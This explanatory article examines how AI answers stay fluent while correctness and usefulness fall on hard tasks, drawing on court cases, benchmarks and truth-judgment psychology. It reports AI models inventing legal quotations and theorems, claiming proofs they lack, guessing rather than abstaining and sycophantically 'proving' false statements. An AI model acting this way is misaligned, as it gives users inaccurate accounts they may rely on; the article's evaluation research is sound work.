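# Fluency and usefulness of AI output on harder tasks

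## What are fluency, correctness and actionable usefulness, and how can they come apart?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT write grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject, including subjects they get wrong. Evaluators therefore have to judge separately how an answer reads (fluency), whether it is true (correctness), and what happens to a person who relies on it (actionable usefulness). The distinction matters most on hard tasks, where a model may write fluently about a problem it cannot solve.

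In a California appeal over an employment dispute, for example, a lawyer wrote drafts of two briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors, and filed them without reading them. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, according to FindLaw's text of the judgment in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025). The fabrications were plausible. One had a case name, a volume and page numbers, and two sentences in the style of a judge on when a party may file a second motion for summary judgment (a request to decide a case without a trial). The cited case exists, but it never mentions summary judgment.

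The opposing lawyers apparently didn't notice the problem until the court raised it. The judges looked up the cases, called the appeal frivolous and fined the lawyer $10,000. His client would probably have lost anyway, since the court also rejected her arguments on their merits. But although the brief looked like legal work, it could not serve its purpose of pointing the court to authority that exists.

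### Three properties and how evaluators score them

Fluency is wording that is grammatical, natural and easy to read. Coherence is the orderly connection of ideas. Neither requires the content to be true. Both are part of surface quality, which covers everything a reader can judge without checking the content, including readability, formatting, tone and length. Correctness is agreement with a trusted answer, a test, a proof check or careful expert judgement. Actionable usefulness is how far a person who acts on the output gets the result they wanted, after accounting for the work of checking and fixing it.

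Evaluators already deliberately score fluency without reference to truth. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used a language model as a judge and told it that a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly. The judge scored relevance to the prompt separately, and human raters followed matching rules. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, told their fluency judge to ignore factual content and relevance, and told the judge looking for a target trait in the text to ignore grammar and fluency. In the guidelines for human graders in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), fluency grading is likewise about "the flow of language, not the accuracy of content".

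Some fluency evaluators are not given the question. Microsoft offers developers automatic evaluators that rate coherence and fluency from 1 to 5, "independent of factual correctness", and the fluency evaluator needs only the response as input. The fluency prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also leaves out the question. Their scores therefore cannot show whether a response answers the question, let alone whether it answers it correctly.

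In practice, the labels overlap. Microsoft's definition of fluency includes coherence, and its definition of coherence requires a response to address the question directly, so a score for writing also partly measures relevance. Two studies that both report "coherence" may have measured different things, so the rubric is a better guide to what a study measured than the name of the score.

Correctness also needs a stated unit. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts graded each step of competition solutions by three leading models of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. Its work was therefore over 50% correct by step and under 6% correct by solution, and a person who needs a valid proof cares about the lower figure.

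Correct content does not guarantee a usable document either. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a government lawyer saved another file over his draft, panicked, and used AI to catch up. The resulting brief contained invented quotations and misstated what several cases had held. The court noted that the brief's legal contentions were valid, but the lawyer lost his job and received a public reprimand over it.

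An output can be useful without being fully correct. A programmer may take a draft with one wrong line, spot the line in a minute and still save an hour. The same draft may not be useful to a beginner who would never find the error. Looking responsive is also a poor guide to being correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.08 between how on-topic an answer was and whether it was correct.

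### Hard to solve, hard to check

Task difficulty is how likely a given person or model is to fail the task. Verification difficulty is how hard it is for a given evaluator to tell a right output from a wrong one in the time allowed. A task can be hard to solve but easy to verify. For example, finding a one-word English anagram of "carthorse" can take a while, but anyone who hears "orchestra" can confirm it in seconds. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factoring a large number, where finding the prime factors is laborious but checking them by multiplication is trivial.

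A long mathematical proof is hard in both respects. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of human labour to grade 200 model solutions, roughly two and a half hours each, even though their graders had the official solutions. The invented quotations in the California brief were easy to check, since a reader could expose each one by opening the cited case, but the lawyer didn't check them.

How hard it is to verify an output depends on the evaluator. When Pandit and colleagues gave the same graded steps to different AI checkers, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 54.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct steps a checker accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. The weaker checkers scored low because they marked nearly every step as correct.

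Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but their success at catching wrong answers had no consistent relation to difficulty. That success depended much more on which model had written the answer, because stronger models made errors that were harder to spot.

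Their definition of difficulty is a useful one because it names the solvers. For a problem x and a set of models G,

d(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ p(x),

where p(x) is the share of one model's attempts that reach the right answer (they sampled 64 per problem) and the sum runs over all the models in the set. A high d(x) means an easy problem. Change the set of models and the same problem gets a different score.

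Which tasks count as hard changes as models improve. Pandit and colleagues describe how benchmarks went from grade-school mathematics to high-school, university and competition problems in about five years, with each new generation of leading models mastering the latest tests. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where human experts grade full written proofs. Any claim that output gets worse "on hard tasks" should therefore specify the model and the date. An experiment from 2023 may still describe what happens at the limit of a model's ability, but different tasks are now at that limit.

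### Approval and the approval gap

An evaluator approves an output by judging it correct or good. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves, and the approval gap is the approval rate minus the correctness rate on the same set of tasks. A model abstains when it declines to answer or responds that it does not know. Researchers have to state how they count abstentions, because a model that stops abstaining can produce both more right answers and more wrong ones.

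The approval gap has an awkward property that a little algebra brings out. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that the evaluator approves, and f the false approval rate. Then

approval gap = (1 − c) × f − c × (1 − t),

or wrong answers let through minus right answers turned away. Take an invented evaluator who approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the gap is −2 percentage points. If the model is right 30% of the time, the gap is +18 points, and the evaluator has not become any more gullible. A wider gap on hard tasks is therefore no proof that the writing has grown more convincing. For that, the false approval rate itself has to rise.

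### The weak form and the strong form

Two claims about hard tasks are easy to run together. The weak form is that fluency holds steady while usefulness falls. The strong form is that fluency rises while usefulness falls. (Both extend naturally to other surface qualities, such as formatting.)

The weak form, if it is true, is easy to explain. Writing a clear paragraph and solving the problem it describes are different skills, and a model may still write clearly about problems that are too hard for it to solve. To support the weak form, a study has to score the same outputs for surface quality and for usefulness at several levels of difficulty, and find that only usefulness drops as difficulty rises. But if nearly every text earns 5 out of 5 for fluency, the fluency scores may stay flat only because the scale is too coarse to register a change.

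To support the strong form, a study has to show that surface quality rises; showing that it stays constant is not enough. The study also has to rule out simpler explanations, for instance that harder questions call for longer answers and raters like length. It has to specify the comparison too, since surface quality might rise from easy tasks to hard ones within a single model, or from an earlier version of a model to a later one on the same tasks. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other. The strong form also needs a cause that adds polish where the content is failing, and training on human approval is the obvious candidate.

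### How an average hides the fall

Suppose an evaluator rates outputs from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, formatting and usefulness, then reports the plain average of the four. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three surface scores | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Usefulness | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Equal-weight mean of all four scores | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

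Usefulness falls by 2 points, but the headline score falls by only 0.2. Usefulness has a quarter of the weight, so its fall lowers the mean by 0.5, and the gain of 0.4 on each of the three surface scores raises it by 0.3. Under the weak form, where the surface scores stay at 4.3, the mean would have dropped to 3.7, and somebody might have noticed the decline.

Using a harmonic mean, a kind of average that low values drag down, helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues combine their scores this way, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one test their judge gave a baseline model 3.97 for following the instruction, 3.65 for fluency and 0.05 for the target trait, which nobody had asked that model to display. They report a harmonic mean of 0.06, whereas an ordinary mean would be about 2.6. On the invented scores above, a harmonic mean would fall from 4.2 to 3.4 if the three surface scores were equal. That drop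 is more visible, but still less than half of the real one.

### Training and judging by approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Typically the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, people choose the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Developers do this after the model has learned to predict text, in a phase called post-training, which also includes training on example answers. Anand and colleagues describe the data for this phase as curated for polished, structured responses that raters prefer. Raters' approval can follow correctness when they are able to check an answer, but otherwise they have to judge it by what they can see.

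Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers train a reward model on people's choices and use it in their place. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. In the standard formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and fitting the model to the recorded choices raises the preferred answer's number and lowers the other's. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. For tasks with a known answer, developers can instead use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with the right one. Pandit and colleagues note that this check is also incomplete, because a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning.

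An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in an evaluation, following written instructions like the fluency rubrics above. Developers often test a judge by how well it agrees with people, though people can also be wrong on hard material. Xu and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings on 432 responses and found a correlation of 0.86, but only for the target-trait score. The wording of a verdict can also mislead. By default, Microsoft's evaluators label a response "pass" if it scores 3 or more for coherence or fluency, even if every sentence contains a false claim.

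## Does text stay fluent when tasks become too hard for the model?

Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* that the language model GPT-3 explained easy and hard puzzles in equally grammatical sentences, but its explanations of the hard ones were much worse. This is a direct test of the weak form, because raters scored the same texts for both fluency and content, at more than one level of difficulty. GPT-3 is long out of date, but few later studies have this design.

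### Easy and hard puzzles in 2022

People and GPT-3 explained the right answers to puzzles from Winogrande, a large collection of commonsense questions. Each puzzle is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, somebody takes a T-shirt and a sweater from a basket on a hot day, and the solver has to say which one they put on. Each explanation was a general if-then rule, with X and Y in place of the two candidates. For the T-shirt puzzle, a person wrote that the cooler garment gets chosen when it is hot outside. GPT-3 wrote, "If X is hot, then Y should be worn," which is grammatical but doesn't explain why the T-shirt is the right answer.

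To rank the items by difficulty, Saha and colleagues trained a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to solve them. After each pass through the training data they recorded the probability p that RoBERTa gave to the right answer. An item's score is the average over all E passes:

confidence = (1/E) × Σ p.

A low score means that RoBERTa rarely got the item right, so the score measures difficulty for RoBERTa, not GPT-3. Saha and colleagues argue, however, that the easiest items for one model are very unlikely to be the hardest for the other. An item can also look hard because its official answer is wrong, so they asked the human writers whether they agreed with the answer and dropped the items where the writers disagreed.

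They collected human explanations for the 500 easiest items, the 500 hardest and 100 in the middle. They set aside 100 items from each group of 500 for the test and used the other 400 as examples for GPT-3, which saw the five most similar to each test item before explaining it. Raters then compared GPT-3's explanation with the human one on grammaticality (syntax and fluency), supportiveness (whether the rule explained why the answer was right) and generalizability (whether the rule would apply to other cases). Three people rated each explanation, and the majority rating counted.

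| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Even | Even |
| Supportiveness | No significant difference | Humans ahead by 40 points |
| Generalizability | Humans ahead by 20 points | Humans ahead by 38 points |

The figures are differences in win rate, the share of comparisons each side won. "Even" means the two win rates for grammaticality were within 10 points of each other, which Saha and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test.

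Human explanations also got worse on the hard items, where only about two-thirds generalised acceptably, but they declined less than GPT-3's. Some of GPT-3's decline therefore comes from the items themselves. The table also understates how far GPT-3 fell, because it compares GPT-3 with people whose explanations got worse too.

In a side experiment, Saha and colleagues kept the test items the same but halved the pool of examples available for GPT-3's prompts. The model's explanations became less supportive, but their grammar did not change.

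This evidence supports the weak form, with some reservations. The prompt gave GPT-3 the right answer, so the model only had to justify it, not find it. A one-sentence rule in a fixed format also leaves little room for bad grammar. And raters scored GPT-3's fluency only against human fluency, so the result shows that the model stayed about as fluent as people, not necessarily that its fluency stayed constant.

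A model can also fail in the opposite way, by explaining an idea well and then being unable to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but performed much worse when they had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. A reader who sees only the fluent, correct definition cannot predict this drop and may overestimate what the model can do.

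### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined how often models that could not solve a task said so. The team, which is not the one behind *Variation in Verification*, tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve from the open scientific project BLOOM. The newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

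The models worked on five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the most populous city within a given distance of another
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming text, for example by rescheduling a conference programme

Zhou and colleagues gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it. They derived the scores from simple features, such as the number of carries in a sum, and calibrated them with a survey of what people expected to find hard. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for instance, has a score of 35. They asked the models every question in 15 wordings.

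They then sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response might be an admission of ignorance, a refusal, or text that isn't an answer.

As questions got harder, the models gave fewer correct answers. They mostly did not decline to answer often enough to make up for this, so they gave more wrong answers. Users could not rely on the models to always answer correctly, or to always decline, in any range of difficulty. Models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

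The "raw" models, which had no post-training, often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer. The tuned models, which had post-training, gave more correct answers but also more wrong answers that looked plausible. GPT-4 almost never avoided answering.

Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. This is i/(a + i), where i is the number of incorrect answers and a the number of avoidant ones. In an invented example, an early model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor is more accurate, but the share rises from 17% to 88%, and a user who believes every answer now makes 35 mistakes instead of 10.

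Much of the avoidance in raw models consisted of text that failed to address the question rather than signs of caution, so tuning did not simply remove caution. When tuned models did avoid a question, their output was more likely to be an explicit "I don't know". Still, plausible errors can mislead people in a way that gibberish does not. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers as right.

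The study is also weaker evidence about fluency than its conclusions might suggest. Zhou and colleagues measured whether a response still looks like an answer when the model has failed. They did not score the writing, and the answer to an anagram is a single word. They also left out models that use external tools or advanced reasoning techniques, and warned that such models might behave differently. Nearly all leading models now use at least one of these.

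### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a similar measure for current systems. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which originally had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models cannot search the web, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

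An AI grader sorts the answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

i/(p + i + a),

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. Apart from the partially correct answers, this is the same fraction that Zhou and colleagues used. It is easier to think of it as a guessing rate. Because it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, it describes every model at the limit of its own knowledge, however much it knows.

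In November 2025 the guessing rate was 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 64% for xAI's Grok 4, the two models with the most correct answers (39% each). Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a guessing rate of 26%, so the ability to answer correctly was evidently separate from the ability to avoid guessing.

Text stays fluent when tasks become too hard for the model. The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

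| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

These are all advanced models, and the highest rate is about 15 times the lowest. Avoidance faded as models developed among those that Zhou and colleagues tested, but this is no longer true in general. At least one developer has built capable models that usually decline to answer when they don't know a fact.

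A model that guesses more can still be the better choice for some purposes. The benchmark's overall index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, so it got about 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has an index of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which implies that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% incorrectly. It gave more right answers than Carbon but nearly four times as many wrong ones. Someone who can easily check each answer may therefore prefer Claude, while someone who can't may prefer Carbon, which leads the index 54 to 48.

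The 2025 and 2026 rates are not comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others before the latest round. The company also does not break the guessing rates down by difficulty, so readers cannot tell whether a model guesses more on harder questions. The answers are mostly names, dates and numbers, so they provide little evidence about prose.

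### A professional tone on legal questions

A contest on the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, provides longer answers from recent systems. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 open-ended questions to five assistants built for this kind of work and three general-purpose baselines.

For each question, an expert wrote up to five criteria that a correct answer had to meet. An AI judge marked each criterion pass or fail. It was also told to judge whether the tone was clear and professional, ignoring whether the content was correct. A human reviewer checked 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of them.

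The systems' answers passed 99.2% of the checks for professional tone, but their correctness varied far more. In one round, a simulated user told each system that its answer might contain hallucinations and asked it to try again. The weakest system passed every tone check in that round but met all the criteria on only 62% of the questions. The best systems also had perfect or nearly perfect tone scores, so a buyer could hardly have told the assistants apart by how they sounded.

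The expert had also labelled each question easy, medium or hard.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 34 | 58 | 18 |
| Average criteria per question | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Answers that missed at least one criterion | 16.6% | 15.8% | 30.8% |
| Criteria missed | 13.0% | 8.4% | 12.6% |

Systems missed no larger a share of individual criteria on hard questions than on easy ones. The failure rate was nearly twice as high on hard questions, but those questions also had twice as many criteria, and so twice as many chances to fail. If a system had a 10% chance of missing any given criterion, regardless of difficulty, it would fail about 17% of the easy questions and 32% of the hard ones, which is very close to the observed rates.

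The statistical tests gave similar results. The correlation between difficulty and meeting every criterion was significant at −0.24, but not after Virgolin and colleagues controlled for the number of criteria. Difficulty did not correlate with whether the systems cited the right articles of the law.

This is therefore modest evidence that correctness falls with difficulty. The hard questions were harder to answer completely, even if no single part of them was harder to get right. That matters to users because an answer that omits one of four legal conditions may be useless to a company that has to meet all four.

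Virgolin and colleagues do not report tone by difficulty, but the overall pass rate for tone limits how much it can have varied. Hard questions made up 16% of the total, so even if every failed tone verdict had been on a hard question, about 95% of the answers to hard questions would still have passed. Tone therefore stayed high as questions got harder, though a pass-or-fail score could miss smaller changes.

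### Olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs show both properties better, because they are long enough to be written well or badly and experts can check whether they are correct. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues began grading models in March 2025 on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best high-school students. They started within hours of the problems' release, so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training, and added more models later.

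The contest has six problems worth 7 points each. Eleven models attempted each problem four times, producing 264 proofs. Two graders who had competed in mathematical olympiads at national level marked each problem. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks.

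The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 conceded that it could not give a rigorous proof. They point out that human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded. Confident wording sometimes hid the step where a proof failed. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini often called a step "trivial" and skipped it, even when the whole argument depended on it.

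The graders also noted how well the models wrote. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro were among the clearest, with solutions that were generally logical and easy to follow. They scored 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42, the lowest totals in the study (one other model also scored 1.2). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 10.3 points but had serious presentation problems, such as putting an entire proof inside the box meant for a final answer.

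However, text does not always stay fluent when tasks are too hard for the model. Two other low-scoring models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ, frequently wrote chaotic solutions that the graders could barely interpret. It's unclear whether the difficulty caused the chaos, because the graders had no solutions to easy problems from the same models for comparison. Petrov and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to write coherent solutions. If so, the clear writing came from separate training that did not improve the mathematics.

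A year later, the same contest was no longer hard for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The graders again considered clarity separately from correctness. They found the proofs of GPT-5.4, a slightly earlier model that scored 95%, the easiest to follow. In 2025, however, some of the clearest proofs had been almost worthless, so a reader could not have told from the style alone whether a proof was correct.

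Meanwhile, the fluent failures had moved to harder material. BrokenArXiv, a MathArena test, consists of results from recent research papers that have been altered to make them false, for example by reversing the direction of an implication. The model is then asked to prove the altered statement. It passes if it recognises that the statement is false or says that it cannot prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof. No model, however capable, can validly prove a false statement, so every claimed proof is a bluff or a mistake.

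Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 4.5% of these false statements, although it answered 58% of the research-level questions in a companion test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16% of the statements and answered 66% of the questions. GPT-5.4 passed on 38% and answered 67%, while GPT-5.5 passed on 72% and answered 74%. Most of the models could therefore do much research-level mathematics and still "prove" false statements.

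However, the test doesn't isolate difficulty, because a request to prove a statement implies that the statement is true. A model may go along with the user even if it would have spotted the error when asked a neutral question. *Beyond Benchmarks* calls the behaviour sycophantic for this reason. The figures also date from May 2026, and the pass rate nearly doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so they are a poor guide to newer models.

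### Does fluency ever rise with difficulty?

None of these studies shows fluency or coherence increasing as tasks get harder, so they do not directly support the strong form as a general claim. But most of them could not have detected such an increase. Saha and colleagues compared GPT-3's grammar only with people's, Virgolin and colleagues used a tone score with almost no room to rise, and Petrov and colleagues included no easy problems. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Jackson and colleagues scored the writing. These studies therefore leave the strong form largely untested.

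Two findings come close to the strong form of the claim, which requires usefulness to fall. In the first, Zhou and colleagues compared raw and tuned models on the same questions and found that failures that had looked like nonsense in the raw models looked like answers in the tuned ones. But the tuned models were also right more often, so the strong form describes, at most, the questions that neither kind of model could answer. On those questions, users of the tuned models received plausible errors instead of obviously useless text, and were worse off if they believed the errors.

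The other concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 2025 olympiad. Petrov and colleagues noticed that it cited theorems and lemmas that did not seem to exist, especially on the problems where it struggled most. On problem 6 it scored zero in all four attempts, and all four cited works that the graders could not find. Much as in the legal briefs with invented quotations, the answers appeared to have more scholarly support where the mathematics was failing.

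That is the pattern the strong form predicts, but it comes from one model in one contest, and the graders described it without reporting a count for each problem. Invented citations are only one part of surface quality, and this model's presentation was poor in other ways. Training on human approval is also not the only possible cause. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to work with internet access and wrote convincing citations when it could not look up sources.

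## Why do people approve well-written wrong answers?

People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read. Psychologists attribute this to processing fluency, which is how easy or hard it feels to take something in. Processing fluency is part of the reader's experience, unlike fluency in the everyday sense, which is a property of the wording. Good wording increases processing fluency, but so do clear type, rhyme, and having seen the claim before.

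Trusting text because it reads easily is sensible as long as such text tends to be true. It causes trouble when a model can write smoothly about anything and the reader can't easily check the content.

### How ease of reading affects judgments of truth

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants heard 40 statements and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as the claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (the correct year is 1949). In a second session, participants heard 20 of the statements again, mixed with 20 new ones, and rated the repeated ones as more likely to be true. Other laboratories have replicated this result many times.

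Memory explains part of the effect, since people may recall having heard a statement and take that as support. But the effect also appears when they don't recognise the statement. In 1992 Begg and colleagues told participants that everything a male voice said was true and everything a female voice said was false, or the reverse. Participants were later more likely to accept statements from the "false" voice than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten which voice the statements came from, but hearing them had still made them easier to process.

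Claims that are easy to take in also seem truer, even without repetition. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz showed people claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that contrasted more or less with the background. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, participants judged the hard-to-read claims true about as often as chance would predict and the easy-to-read ones more often, whether or not the claims were true. People also find sayings more believable when they rhyme, as in "Birds of a feather flock together" compared with "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* cites a similar result for speech that is easy to understand.

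However, legibility has only a small effect on how true people judge a statement to be. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). In one experiment, statements in high-contrast colours averaged 4.36 and those in low-contrast colours averaged 4.26. In another, the averages were 4.32 and 4.08.

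Vogel and colleagues also tested familiar content. Participants first read paraphrases of some of the claims, so only the meaning was familiar when they rated them. For example, a sentence about the second of Gulliver's travels was paraphrased as one about the second place Gulliver went to. Familiar claims averaged 4.52 and 4.61 in the two experiments, against 4.09 and 3.79 for new ones. Familiar meaning therefore had roughly three to four times the effect of text that was easy to see. They suggest that contrast may matter more when people have no better basis for judging, but they did not test this.

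An AI assistant's answer is usually easy to follow as well as easy to see, so the larger effect is probably more relevant. The comparison is loose, however, because repeating a claim differs from writing it well, and a one-line trivia statement gives a reader far less to judge than a legal brief or a proof.

It would be risky to assume that people would check AI output more carefully if it were harder to read. Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the font was hard to read, as if the extra effort had made them think. However, *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that this result has been difficult to replicate.

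### When ease is a good guide

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are justified in using ease as a sign of truth, provided that most of the statements they meet are true. Suppose that exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

p(true | fluent) = p(true),

where p(true) is the share of true statements among those the person has met. If the share is above one half, a statement that feels easy is more likely to be true than false.

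In this calculation, ease only marks a statement as part of a collection that is mostly true, without separating the true statements from the false ones. Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons why ease might also be informative in itself. First, people should hear the true figure for the height of the Great Pyramid more often than any particular false one, because there is only one true figure and any number of false ones. Second, true statements fit together, and material that fits together is easier to process.

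A language model weakens both reasons. It can produce a false figure as easily as the true one, and it can make an invalid argument seem coherent.

The calculation also shows how the habit can backfire. If a person accepts a share j of the statements that feel easy, regardless of their truth, the share of correct judgments is

p(true) × j + (1 − p(true)) × (1 − j).

Reber and Unkelbach assume that a reader accepts 60% of statements, because students in one experiment accepted about that share of the difficult statements they had seen before. If 90% of the statements are true, this reader judges 58% of them correctly. If only 30% are true, as might happen when a model answers questions beyond its ability, the reader judges 46% correctly, which is worse than chance. A reader who accepts 90% of statements judges 82% correctly in the first case and 34% in the second.

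People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In 2007, Unkelbach trained participants on statements that were false when easy to read and true when hard to read. The participants then judged both easy-to-read and repeated statements less likely to be true. But when Silva and colleagues later presented contrast and repetition together, participants distrusted high contrast and still trusted repetition. Similarly, a user who has learned to be wary of one kind of polish, such as confident formatting, may still trust another.

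How easy a text feels to read also depends on what the reader already believes. In the five experiments in *Truth feels easy* (712 participants), people rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false. The difference disappeared for statements whose truth they did not know. Ease can therefore reflect knowledge on familiar questions, but it is less related to truth on unfamiliar ones.

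### A model of a rater

A small statistical model shows how a sensible rater can reject an answer on one task and approve an equally bad, equally polished answer on another. Let q be the true quality of an answer. Across all answers, q averages 0 and has a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of spread). The rater can't see q but has two clues to it:

- a surface cue, s = q + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1
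- a check of the content, c = q + noise, where the noise has a variance of v

The number v stands for verification difficulty. It is low when a rater can run a program or look up a quotation, and high when the rater has to judge a long proof in an unfamiliar field.

If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of q is a weighted average in which each piece of information counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. The rater's starting expectation of 0 has a weight of 1, the surface cue has a weight of 1, and the check has a weight of 1/v. The estimate is therefore

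(s + c/v) / (2 + 1/v).

Suppose the answer looks very good (s = 2) but the check suggests it is below average (c = −1), and the rater approves anything with an estimate above 0.

| | Easy check (v = 0.25) | Hard check (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the surface cue | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the check | 4 | 0.25 |
| Estimated quality | −0.33 | +0.78 |
| Verdict | Reject | Approve |

The two clues are the same in both columns. The verdict changes because the rater correctly gives less weight to a less reliable check. For these values of s and c, the verdict changes from rejection to approval once v exceeds 0.5.

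So far the rater has made no mistake, because style does track quality in this model. That may be roughly true of human writing, where someone who can write a clear, well-organised proof has often understood the problem. But if an AI can write with the same polish however bad its answer is, s is always 2 and style carries no information. A rater who knew this would ignore style. The best estimate would then be c/(1 + v), which is −0.8 with the easy check and −0.2 with the hard one. The rater would reject the answer in both cases, though only narrowly with the hard check.

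The same assumptions give a false approval rate for answers with a true quality of −1 and a constant polish of 2, if the result of the check varies at random around −1.

| Share of these bad answers approved | Easy check (v = 0.25) | Hard check (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who still trusts style | 16% | Over 99% |
| Rater who ignores style | 2% | 31% |

When checking is hard, even the rater who ignores style approves more bad answers, because the check is less reliable. Trusting style makes the problem much worse. The writing is equally polished in all four cells, so the strong form doesn't have to be true for the false approval rate to rise steeply. The rate can rise because checking gets harder while the writing stays good.

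The model predicts that style sways people more when they can't check the content, since adding one unit of polish raises the estimate by 0.17 with the easy check and by 0.44 with the hard one. These numbers are invented, and real raters do not compute weighted averages, but an experiment could test the prediction if it varied both the polish of the answers and the difficulty of checking them. Each of the following experiments varies at most one of these, and some vary neither.

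### People checking answers of varying difficulty

Zhou and colleagues, who found that newer models increasingly gave wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided the question, also tested whether people could spot the errors. Participants saw outputs from the same five kinds of task and marked each one "correct", "incorrect", "avoidant" or "unsure". The dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct.

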